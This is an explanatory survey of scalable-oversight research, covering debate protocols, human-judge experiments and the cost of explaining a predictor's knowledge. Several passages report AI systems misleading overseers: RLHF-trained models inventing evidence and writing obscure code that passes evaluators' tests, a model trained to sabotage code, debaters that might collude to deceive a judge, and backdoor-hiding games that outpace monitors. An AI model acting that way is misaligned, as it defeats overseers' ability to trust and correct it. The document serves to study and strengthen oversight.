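The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The prover also gets a small reward at the start if an answer sampled from the estimator's first probability matches the prover's answer.

Suppose the prover breaks a false claim into ten subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to be true. Exactly one subclaim is false, but neither debater can tell which. The estimator gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and says that exactly one is false. These estimates imply that the original claim is false, which the estimator had already said, so the prover gains nothing from the comparison. Now suppose the prover picks a subclaim for a person to judge and bets that 90% is too low. It gains 0.1 if the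 subclaim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false, so its average gain is zero.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a guarantee for each debater. Both depend on the number of rounds, *d*, and on a number *ρ* that measures how easily errors in the subclaims could overturn the conclusion. If the prover can answer all the subquestions in an argument that is stable enough, it can earn an average of at least 1 ÷ *ρ*ᵈ⁺¹ by being honest, however the estimator behaves. For every prover strategy, there is an estimator that limits the prover's average earnings to *P* ÷ *ρ*ᵈ⁺¹ + *η*, where *P* is the share of questions the prover answers correctly and *η* is a margin that shrinks as the estimator uses more computation.

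For example, with *ρ* = 4 and *d* = 5, an honest prover that can always answer correctly earns at least 1/4,096 per debate. A prover that answers 80% of questions correctly earns at most 0.8/4,096 plus the margin. So if the margin is small enough, the prover does best by answering nearly every question correctly.

An argument is *ρ*-stable if changing the true answer to each subclaim with a probability of at most *ε* changes the conclusion with a probability of at most *ρ* × *ε*, whatever *ε* is and however the changes are coordinated. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims has *ρ* = 10, because if each subclaim has a 10% chance of failing, the failures can be coordinated so that one always fails. An argument from many studies is more stable. If two thirds of the studies find that a drug works, overturning the majority means discrediting a sixth of all studies, which is a quarter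 of the favourable ones. This argument has *ρ* = 4 no matter how many studies there are.

The claim that a camera's memory is intact because all 1,024 blocks are intact has *ρ* = 1,024, so an honest prover would need a more stable argument. If none exists, the protocol rejects the claim even when it is true and both debaters know it. The estimator's guarantee doesn't require stability, so the method gives up some usefulness to avoid accepting false claims. This seems a sensible trade for the vault, though it may exclude the plans people most need help with.

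The proof also doesn't show how to train the estimator. It constructs the estimator by repeatedly correcting its probabilities against the true answers, which nobody has. This shows that a good estimator of limited size exists, but not that training would find it. The limit on its size includes a factor of 2^(3*q*) for *q* subclaims, which is about a billion for ten. The guarantee against a dishonest prover holds on average over many questions, not for each one. An earlier version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which three of the co-authors found and corrected.

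### Debate protocols from October 2026

Li and colleagues keep the stability requirement but get a guarantee for every question. In their protocol, a debater breaks its claim into subclaims and says which are true. The opponent can win at once by showing that the argument is too sensitive to errors. Otherwise, the opponent picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities it can calculate from the argument's structure.

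They imagine an AI social scientist that defends a modelling assumption by claiming two thirds of the published papers support it. If the majority doesn't support it, the AI must have misrepresented at least a sixth of all the papers. The opponent picks a paper at random from the two thirds, so it has at least a one in four chance of catching a lie. If the AI claims instead that 50 of 99 papers support the assumption, one misrepresented paper could change the result, and the opponent can object that the argument is too sensitive.

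Over *d* rounds, the chance of catching a lie is at least 1 in *ρ*ᵈ. With 99 papers per claim and five rounds, the full argument ends in 99⁵ (about 9.5 billion) subclaims, but if *ρ* = 4, at least 1 debate in 1,024 exposes a lie, so a few thousand debates would probably be enough to catch one. Honesty is also the best strategy whatever the other debater does, which should make training easier than in prover-estimator debate, where the estimator's best strategy depends on the prover's.

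They also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning that it can obtain judgements but uses no information about how people reach them. Any such protocol needs on the order of *ρ*ᵈ judgements. Further progress would require using some knowledge of how people judge.

Debate still needs one side to argue for the truth, which is worrying if both debaters are copies of an untrusted model. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement for computations whose results stay the same when a small fraction *ε* of the human judgements change. A single model gives its conclusion and commits to all the judgements behind it. If the conclusion is false, more than a fraction *ε* of those judgements must be wrong, so a random sample will probably include a wrong one. With *ε* at 5%, 60 random checks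 would miss every wrong judgement less than 5% of the time. Before each question, the checker resets the model to a saved state so that its answer can't depend on the other questions.

In the experiment, an image classifier stood in for the human judge. The checker needed a median of about 76 judgements, whereas running the largest computation directly would have taken about 67 million. The protection fails if the model can store notes somewhere that the reset doesn't erase. People also have to write out the computation in advance as a circuit, which would be hard for a question like whether a thief has been in the vault.

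### When the human judge is wrong

The basic versions of these methods assume that people judge the smallest claims correctly. Irving describes debate and amplification as shortcuts for evaluating a huge computation that people could, in principle, work through branch by branch. The shortcut is safe only if training for debate produces a slightly disturbed version of the full computation, and if the full computation stays safe under such disturbances. A systematic human bias can make the full computation itself unsafe. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, warn that evaluators' biases can cause this kind of error.

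UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a way to tolerate some of these errors. Suppose people answer at most a fraction *ε* of questions wrongly, but nobody knows which ones. One debater argues to the judge that a claim is true, and the opponent may overwrite the human answers to any questions it chooses, up to a fraction *ε* of the total. If both debaters have unlimited computation, the claim can win only if some argument for it survives every such set of changes. Irving was less sure what would happen with limited computation.

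The opponent can't list in advance every question whose answer it would overwrite, because the list would be too long. Irving suggests saving a copy of the opponent at the start and asking it about each question as it comes up. The trainers reset the copy every time and test it on a random sample of questions to check that it doesn't overwrite too many answers. However, the copy may have to think through a great deal before the debate begins.

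A harder problem is deciding which questions to count. People might be right about 99% of the questions they normally encounter, but trained debaters might steer towards strange questions that fall mostly within the other 1%. Developers could instead count the questions that debates reach, which they can identify by watching the trained debaters. But they would then have to assume that people are right about 99% of those questions.

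The allowance may also be too large. If it covers 1% of a million possible questions, the opponent can overwrite 10,000 answers, which might cover every possible question about the camera's memory. A commenter on the proposal raised a similar objection, using questions about whether a computer program ever stops. Another suggestion in the discussion was to raise *ε* until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it a little. This would base the allowance on how large it can be without preventing useful progress, rather than on how often people are wrong.

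Even with a good value for *ε*, some small questions may have no clear answer. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that breaking up a hard research question often leaves parts that experts still disagree about, such as how relevant an experiment is. Breaking up the question still helps if people judge the parts better than they would judge the whole, but we don't yet know how often they do.

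They also argue that existing methods have no satisfactory way to combine uncertain answers that depend on one another. Suppose ten sensors all show the diamond in place, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 1 in 10 billion. If the same trick would fool all of them, the chance is 1 in 10. Prover-estimator debate lets the estimator specify how the parts of a claim depend on one another, but it assumes that each part is definitely true or false and that a fixed rule turns the parts into a conclusion.

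### The counterexample that remains if everything works

Christiano and colleagues set these difficulties aside and assume, for the sake of argument, that the methods work, though they acknowledge that there may be no safe way to train such assistants. In this optimistic case, the assistants are good at science and describe their results as honestly as their abilities and resources allow. Christiano had already spent time looking for obstacles to debate and amplification, and he thought the most severe ones would remain even then.

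The counterexample to this strategy is that training assistants to explain everything the predictor knows might take far more computation than training the predictor, which only has to forecast. If computation has to be kept to a competitive level, the overseer might learn only part of what the predictor knows. A reporter that simulates the assisted overseer would still miss a theft that can't be recognized without the rest.

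## How much AI assistance has improved human judgement in experiments

In the counterexample to AI assistance, the assistants are as honest and capable as anyone could hope. Experiments with people have tested only whether current assistants make human judges any more accurate. They often do, by between a few and nearly 20 percentage points, but some of the same kinds of help have also led people into mistakes they wouldn't have made alone.

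AI assistance can raise a judge's average accuracy without removing any of the disagreement cases in which the model knows better. Suppose that a judge working alone gets 30 of 100 questions wrong, and that the model gets 20 of those 30 right. If assistance leads the judge to the right answer only on the 10 questions that the model also got wrong, perhaps by turning up a useful web page, the judge's accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, but the judge still gets the other 20 wrong. Confident errors can also increase while total errors fall. This happens if the judge was unsure about most of the original 30 wrong answers but feels certain about the 20 that remain.

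Disagreement cases matter most for training a reporter. Confident errors also matter, because an overseer who skips doubtful questions won't catch them. Nearly every study reports average accuracy because it is the easiest of the three to measure. To count disagreement cases, researchers need an independent way to tell what the model knows. So far they have had only rough methods, such as giving the model a text that the judge can't see or checking whether the model answers correctly by itself.

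### Critiques and hidden texts

In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to criticize summaries, and people who read the critiques found more of the flaws. Two years later, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained CriticGPT to criticize computer code. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) report in *Human-AI Complementarity* that CriticGPT did better than individual people, but that people working with it were no more accurate than CriticGPT alone. There may still be reasons to involve a person if nobody trusts the critic.

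Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) and Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) deliberately created the knowledge gap by having debaters argue about a text that the judge couldn't see. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the results. Debate worked better than consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong. Debates between stronger models also helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive improved the results.

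Hiding the text comes close to isolating disagreement cases, since the experimenters know that the debaters have the relevant facts. It also makes the judge's job much easier than the overseer's, because a debater can quote the decisive sentence and the judge will understand it. Results are weaker when nothing is hidden. In the studies that Carro and colleagues review, debate without a hidden text did not consistently beat having the judge answer the question directly, and it helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

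### Two advisers or one

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which people already have strong opinions. Of the 68 judges, half held mainstream views about it and half held sceptical ones. They assessed claims such as that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical masks do. The advisers were copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers supplied with relevant scientific sources. Each judge gave an answer and a confidence rating, questioned the advisers over three rounds, and then answered again. In the comparison condition, a single adviser argued for an answer chosen at random.

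Carro and colleagues ran a newer trial with less familiar topics and a stronger model. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about 10 little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Judges picked the statement they believed, read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. About half of the judges started with a false general belief about the topic, for instance that supersonic aircraft have never existed. The debaters had no text that was hidden from the judges. The researchers inferred from benchmark scores and the judges' lack of expertise that the model was more capable than the judges.

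| Task and form of help | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 claims, one adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Unfamiliar science, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Unfamiliar science, one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate raised average accuracy in both trials, but a single adviser did not raise it in either. In the COVID-19 trial, the 10-point difference in final accuracy is unlikely to be chance (*p* < 0.01), but most of it came from judges with mainstream views. Among sceptical judges the difference was only 4.7 points, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.2).

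The newer result is less secure than the 16-point rise suggests. The rise is statistically significant (*p* = 0.028), but the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so a group that guessed again would probably have improved too. The trial had no third group that answered twice without help, which would have shown how large this effect is. The percentages also imply only about 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the single-adviser group, so the 9-point difference in final accuracy has a margin of error of roughly 15 points either way.

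Carro and colleagues tested whether judges learn something from a debate that they can apply to other questions. Some judges read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a different claim on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% before the debate. Their final accuracy was nearly the same as that of judges who answered the question under debate, but the researchers couldn't rule out that the improvement was due to chance.

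Pooling the judges' answers improved accuracy more. When the researchers took a weighted vote among small groups of judges who had read the debates, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Groups that discussed the debate afterwards did no better for it, staying at the roughly 62% they had already reached after the debate. But a vote only cancels mistakes that the judges don't share, so it would probably not remove the systematic mistakes that a human simulator can copy.

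Debates of this kind helped AI judges much less reliably than they helped people, though trainers might prefer AI judges because people are slow and expensive. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that just missed statistical significance. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

### When the adviser is wrong

In the COVID-19 trial, the single adviser made little difference on average because two large effects nearly cancelled out. The table shows how often judges ended up right, with the number of sessions in brackets.

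| | Judge right at first | Judge wrong at first |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser argues for the true answer | 89.6% (135) | 74.7% (83) |
| Adviser argues for the false answer | 49.3% (140) | 18.9% (90) |

With the columns combined, judges started out right in a little over 60% of sessions, whether or not the adviser argued for the truth. They ended up right in about 84% of the sessions where it did and about 37% of those where it didn't. About half of the judges who knew the right answer gave it up when the adviser argued against it.

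So a single adviser that always argued for the truth would have helped more than a debate, after which judges were right 70.1% of the time. On these figures, a single adviser would do better on average if it argued for the truth more than about 70% of the time. The case for debate is that an overseer may not know whether an adviser is truthful that often. Even an adviser that usually argues for the truth could mislead the overseer in the few cases that matter most.

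Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, examined a similar trade-off with an assistant that gave its own conclusion instead of arguing for an assigned one. They hired people online to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker judged the same sentences by searching the web, quoting evidence, reasoning about it and giving a verdict. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time and the fact-checker 87.7%. But on the 280 of 1,918 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, its accuracy was only 60.5%, about 11 percentage points below that of a majority vote of the raters. The researchers therefore left those sentences to people and compared nine forms of help, with about 72 raters for each.

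Raters did best when they saw only the search results and the quoted evidence, without the fact-checker's reasoning or verdict. On sentences where the verdict was right, this evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. Where the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 61.5% without the evidence and 64.0% with it, which was not a significant difference. Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict were right on 86% of the sentences where the verdict was right, but they did significantly worse than unaided raters where it was wrong. Overall, they were no more accurate than unaided raters.

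Of the recent trials, this one comes closest to counting disagreement cases. Among the sentences that the fact-checker judged correctly, unaided raters misjudged 28.7%, raters given evidence misjudged 20.7%, and raters given the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict misjudged 14%. Showing the reasoning and verdict removed the most disagreement cases but did not improve average accuracy, because raters also adopted the fact-checker's mistakes. The fact-checker can only loosely be said to have "known" these answers, since its confidence was at most 62% on all of them.

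An overseer who adopts the model's mistakes may do less harm to a reporter's training labels than to fact-checking, because the direct translator would make the predictor's mistakes too. But this is reassuring only if the assistant's verdict is its honest conclusion, and an overseer who defers to the verdict can't tell whether it is.

In debate, one of the nine forms of help, raters saw two write-ups of the fact-checker's evidence and reasoning, one for each verdict. They did about as well as raters with no help. Debate may have worked better in the COVID-19 trial because judges there had three rounds and could ask questions, while these raters had a single round. The baseline may also matter, since debate was compared here with raters who could research the sentences online themselves, and in the COVID-19 trial with an adviser who was wrong half the time.

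In a later round, after the raters had gained experience, their unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and showing them evidence no longer made a measurable difference. Showing them everything, including verdicts and confidence scores, now made them less accurate than no help. Practice may also explain part of the study's best result, 91.3% accuracy, which came from having raters with evidence judge the 280 doubtful sentences and the fact-checker judge the rest. The researchers compared this with 89.3% for the same arrangement with unaided raters from the first round, but with unaided raters from the later round it reached 90.3%.

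Some tasks seem to suit assistance better. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for checking whether a case meets the requirements for a default judgment, a ruling that a court makes when the defendant hasn't responded. People with the assistant were faster and more accurate than people without it, and they also performed better than the assistant alone. Some relied on it too much, but they still caught most of its mistakes. It probably helps that people can check a legal requirement quickly once they've been shown the relevant document. An overseer could rarely check an unfamiliar attack on a camera that way.

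### Labels that move towards the model

Trainers who can't check a label directly often treat agreement between people as a sign of quality. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, found that an AI assistant can produce this agreement by itself. They hired 410 people to label quotes from community conversations with themes such as "family and friends" or "mistrust or skepticism". In the main experiment, which used conversations about COVID-19 in New York, five people labelled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

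Without suggestions, these majorities chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 had picked for the same quotes. When people could see GPT-4's labels, the majorities chose between 81% and 87% of them, depending on the display. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five people chose rose from 8% without suggestions to 38% when the screen highlighted the labels in advance. People who saw suggestions felt more confident in their answers but did no better on questions testing whether they understood the task.

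Schroeder and colleagues then used the labels to calculate GPT-4's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels it finds. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from unaided people, but the same answers scored 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions.

The themes are partly a matter of interpretation, so there was no answer key, and the new labels weren't necessarily worse. The experiment measured how much the labels changed, not average accuracy, confident errors or disagreement cases. But the inflated score points to a risk in testing reporters. If the people who supply the test answers have taken advice from a model that misses the same things the reporter does, the reporter will look more truthful than it is.

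### How sure the judges were

Rahman and colleagues measured confidence as well as accuracy. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability someone gives an answer and the truth, counted as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better, and a person who answered 50% every time would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates, slightly better than that, and 0.335 after sessions with a single adviser, a good deal worse. Both groups were overconfident, most of all when they were more than 80% sure.

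Confident mistakes were also hard to correct. Among judges who started out wrong and at least 70% confident, only a third changed to the right answer after a debate, compared with 42% after consulting a single adviser, though that difference could be chance. Judges who started out right and at least 70% confident were much less likely to end up wrong after a debate (13.1%) than after consulting a single adviser (26.7%).

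One proposed remedy for bad labels is to keep only those the overseer is sure about. Carro and colleagues' data allow a test of this with ordinary people as overseers. After reading a debate, people judged correctly 61.3% of the time, and 75.0% of the time when their confidence was at least 85 out of 100. Trainers who used this cutoff would discard nearly three quarters of the labels, and a quarter of those they kept would still be wrong. Christiano and colleagues had hoped for error rates below 1 in 10,000. The trial doesn't include the same figures for judgements made before the debate, so it can't show whether debate reduced the number of confident errors.

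### Assistants that train on approval

None of these trials trained an assistant on the verdicts of the people it was helping, as critique and debate eventually would. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when a model is trained for approval with no opponent to expose it. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), a model earns reward for outputs that people, or a stand-in for them, approve of.

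The researchers started with two small open models, each with 7 billion parameters. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. They trained each model further with a reward meant to resemble human approval. People then judged outputs for 250 questions per task without knowing whether the original or the retrained model had produced them. The judges had three minutes to check an answer against the passage, or ten minutes to read and test a program.

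| Task and source of the reward | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, general user preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Passages, ratings of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After the models were retrained, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their outputs, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the retrained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't being careless. The question-answering model had become better at inventing or selecting evidence, and the programming model had learned to write programs that were hard to read and passed the few tests people tried. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of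 the benchmark's own tests, whereas the original model's program passed 58.3% of them.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with actual correctness as the reward. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong, so the main problem was the flawed reward. The study is a small-scale example of the mechanism that ELK researchers worry about, in which a flawed reward teaches a model to mislead people. The models were weak by current standards, and the judges had little time. The study also didn't test whether a critic or an opposing debater would have caught the misleading answers.

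After the passage training, judges were also 100% sure of more wrong answers. It is harder to tell what happened to disagreement cases, because nobody knows whether the models had the right answers internally. The researchers tried to find out by probing the models' internal activity, but on the retrained programming model the probe did little better than guessing. A similar probe had almost perfectly identified faulty programs from a model that other researchers had trained to sabotage code. Perhaps the retrained model didn't internally represent that its programs were wrong, or perhaps it did and the probe measured the wrong signal.

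Current models are far more persuasive than those were. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AI systems and people try to change strangers' opinions about British policy in text conversations. One group of human persuaders was made up of 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, who had chosen the issues and been paid to prepare for about eight hours. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did on a 100-point scale. After the debaters had practised against the AI and studied what it would have written in their place, its lead was still 4.1 points.

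The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human speed. The limit cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. The total number of claims was a better predictor of how far opinions moved than the number of accurate claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

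Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions on questions with no agreed answer, so their results don't show whether people became more or less accurate. Each persuader also spoke unopposed, like a single adviser. In a debate, an opponent could point out false claims, and the experiment suggests this is essential because judges can't be relied on to spot them themselves. Limiting length might also help, and Carro and colleagues told their debaters to keep each turn within 100 words. But the persuasion experiment doesn't show whether a limit weakens false arguments more than true ones.

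Among the people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's persuasive effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline would do little to help someone training a reporter, because they collect the label right after the conversation.

### Weaker judges and stronger debaters

If models keep improving while human judges stay much the same, average accuracy in today's trials matters less than how quickly it falls as the gap grows. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated this using AI models on both sides. They treated oversight as a game and gave each model two Elo ratings, like those of chess players, one for its skill as the overseer and one for its skill as the opponent. If the overseer's rating is *G* and the opponent's is *H*, the overseer's chance of winning is

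1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*) ÷ 400)).

With equal ratings the chance is 50%, and an overseer whose rating is 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time.

They then measured how the ratings changed with a model's general capability, using its score on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. In debates on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests whether models give truthful answers, more capable models were better judges but no better at misleading a judge. Two other question sets gave similar results, and on a fourth neither skill changed much. But in a game about hiding backdoors in computer code, the attacker's skill rose faster than the overseer's.

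Engels and colleagues used these trends to estimate how well a chain of models could oversee a much stronger one, with each model checking the next. For a total gap of 400 points in general capability, they put the chance of success at 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for the other three games they studied, with lower chances for stronger systems. Debate's figure is close to the 50% a judge would get by picking between two answers at random. The estimate also assumes that the debaters really oppose each other, and the researchers note that advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge. No people judged these games, so the fitted trends don't show how quickly a human overseer's accuracy would fall.

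## When predicting costs less than explaining

Better assistants might fix many of the failures in these trials, but the counterexample from Christiano and colleagues would still apply, because it concerns how much work understanding takes.

They use "doing science" to mean all the ordinary ways people change their picture of the world, and admit that most are less glamorous than the phrase suggests. A cook who finds out why a sauce keeps splitting is doing science in this sense, and so is a laboratory testing a new alloy. Even if AI assistants helped, the result would be a series of changes to that picture that people understand.

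The predictor learns by gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. The training program measures the error in the network's forecasts, calculates which small change to each of the network's numbers would reduce it, makes those changes, and repeats this many times. The changes have to improve the forecasts, whether or not anyone can understand them.

Science and gradient descent won't necessarily gain the same knowledge from the same amount of computation. Christiano and colleagues suggest that science might be more efficient where new concepts describe what familiar things are made of, since people can then follow how the new structures produce the old ones. Gradient descent might be more efficient where a good forecast depends on thousands of weak correlations, each of which means little alone.

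Christiano and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape. They find it very plausible that a more powerful successor would cost much less to train than a model that could break down and explain why a particular protein folds as it does, though this is an intuition they don't support with figures. Biologists might then get their best predictions from networks about which they knew only that the predictions were good. Christiano and colleagues don't assume that developers will need such networks only for narrow subjects like proteins, because in the worst case AI systems would quickly build broad models of the world that nobody can understand.

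### What the budget leaves unexplained

A competitive safety method can add only a little computation. Suppose that training the predictor takes 100 units of compute and that the safety method may add 10. The compute figures below are invented. Each includes both training assistants that can discover the fact and running them to teach it.

| What the predictor has learned | Cost of explaining it | Running total |
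|---|---|---|
| Software vulnerabilities in the camera | 1 | 1 |
| How repeated reads disturb a memory chip | 3 | 4 |
| How heat shifts the timing of the door sensors | 6 | 10 |
| How 10,000 weak electrical signals can freeze the picture | 40 | 50 |
| How those signals depend on the weather and the city's power supply | 150 | 200 |

The overseer learns the first three facts before the budget runs out. Explaining everything would bring the total to 300 units, but the budget is 110. Even an allowance of 50 would leave out the last row.

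The condition may get harder to meet as predictors grow. Christiano and colleagues would like the extra compute to rise more slowly than the compute used by the predictor. If it rose with the square root, a predictor that used 10,000 units would have an allowance of 100 units, or 1%, compared with 10% for a predictor that used 100 units. The larger predictor would probably also contain more information that needed explaining.

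Developers could avoid the extra work by restricting the predictor to concepts that people already understand, but a restricted predictor might forecast less well and so be uncompetitive. They could also build the assistants out of the predictor, which has already learned the facts. They would then need a way to tell whether an assistant's explanation matched what the predictor had learned, which is close to the original problem.

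The breaker's new reporter uses the best human-understandable model of the world that the budget allows, here the first three rows, and reasons from it as well as it can. It is a simulator of the strengthened overseer. As far as the overseer and the assistants can tell, it answers every training question correctly. Later the vault's AI picks a plan that uses the 10,000 signals to freeze the picture. The reporter finds no sign of a trick in its model and answers that the diamond is safe, while the direct translator reports that it is gone.

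To report the theft, the direct translator has to locate the diamond in the predictor's computation, which it can do without explaining how the signals froze the picture. Teaching a person enough to label the example takes much more work. A truthful reporter that needs little computation might therefore exist even though it is infeasible to produce the labels that would single it out.

### Could people learn whatever gradient descent learns?

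Christiano and colleagues say the counterexample would fail if the builder could give a good argument that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can, but they don't see how that argument would go. The builder can propose experiment after experiment and ask whether each would teach people about some feature of the world, and the breaker can say "no" every time. To win, the builder has to find a contradiction in those answers.

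The builder has to show that people could gain the predictor's knowledge in a form that lets them answer questions about thieves and diamonds, and that this would take little more computation than training the predictor did. Showing that people could reproduce the result of training wouldn't be enough. A vast team could carry out gradient descent by hand, with each person doing a little of the arithmetic, and end up with exactly the predictor's numbers. They could then forecast the video and still know nothing about the camera.

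The breaker's counterexample seems to succeed under the rules of the game, but it is much weaker as a forecast about real systems. It gives no estimate of how much a real predictor would know that people couldn't feasibly learn. It also compares the effort required for two kinds of discovery, but people who already have a trained predictor can study how it works, which may take far less effort than discovering the same facts from scratch. People could also adopt the model that gradient descent finds, as imitative generalization proposes.

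### Proofs that a computer has checked and nobody understands

In some recent cases in mathematics, AI systems have produced results faster than people could absorb them. People can check whether a proof is correct without understanding it, that is, without knowing enough about why it works to use its ideas elsewhere.

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, most of them produced by an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates that the computation for an average result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, but Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error and revised fourteen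 others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be right or fixable, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he worried about the majority that had no Lean proof.

The papers were harder to read than to produce. A mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) described a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, has no doubt that mathematicians could do many new things with the ideas in these papers, if and when they understand them.

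The gap was even wider with the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, with no human-readable version. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge said he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out. Checking the proof took a day. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes compiling all 175,187 files, confirming that the theorems relied only on Lean's standard axioms, and running a second, independently written checker.

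Efforts to explain the proof have made some progress. Five days after the release, a group at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite it in about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 of its original length. By then, Rubinstein had written a 265-page guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems, but the guide relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright. In December, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understood the proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

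An overseer who learns from a readable account of a proof may still not learn the argument that the computer checked. OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, came with a paper and a computer-checked version in Lean. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the two did not correspond. Hansen thought the Lean code probably contained a solution, and OpenAI said its models might have come up with two distinct proofs.

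These cases show that correct results can come well before people understand them, but they don't closely match the counterexample. A finished proof is a chain of explicit steps built on definitions that mathematicians already share, so the model's work looks more like automated science than like a predictor whose knowledge is stored in its trained parameters. This gives the builder some encouragement about what AI assistants could do. The published costs also cover only the search for answers, not the model's training, and no one has estimated the computation needed to make people understand the results.

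The vault also has no equivalent of Lean. Mathematicians can write the Riemann hypothesis as an exact formal statement and agree on what it means, so they could trust 17 million lines after reading the statements of five theorems and running the checks. To do the same for the diamond, people would have to define "the diamond is in the room" in terms of the predictor's variables, and anyone who could do that would already have the direct translator.

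### Code that outruns its reviewers

Most work has no complete automatic check, so the shortage of human attention matters more there. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set out in June 2025 to double the number of pull requests per engineer with AI tools. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that colleagues can review before it is added. The researchers had records of 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

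By the end, the company handled 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, about 90% of them labelled as written by AI. It had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load had roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

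On these figures, 11 of every 100 pull requests in the earlier period went without human review. For every 100 pull requests it handled then, the company later handled about 310, of which about 99 went without human review, so the number of unreviewed pull requests rose ninefold.

The code didn't obviously get worse. Engineers didn't undo a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. The measures would also miss faults nobody had noticed, which matter most for an overseer. The study covered one company that didn't limit its spending on AI tools, so its experience is probably more extreme than most.

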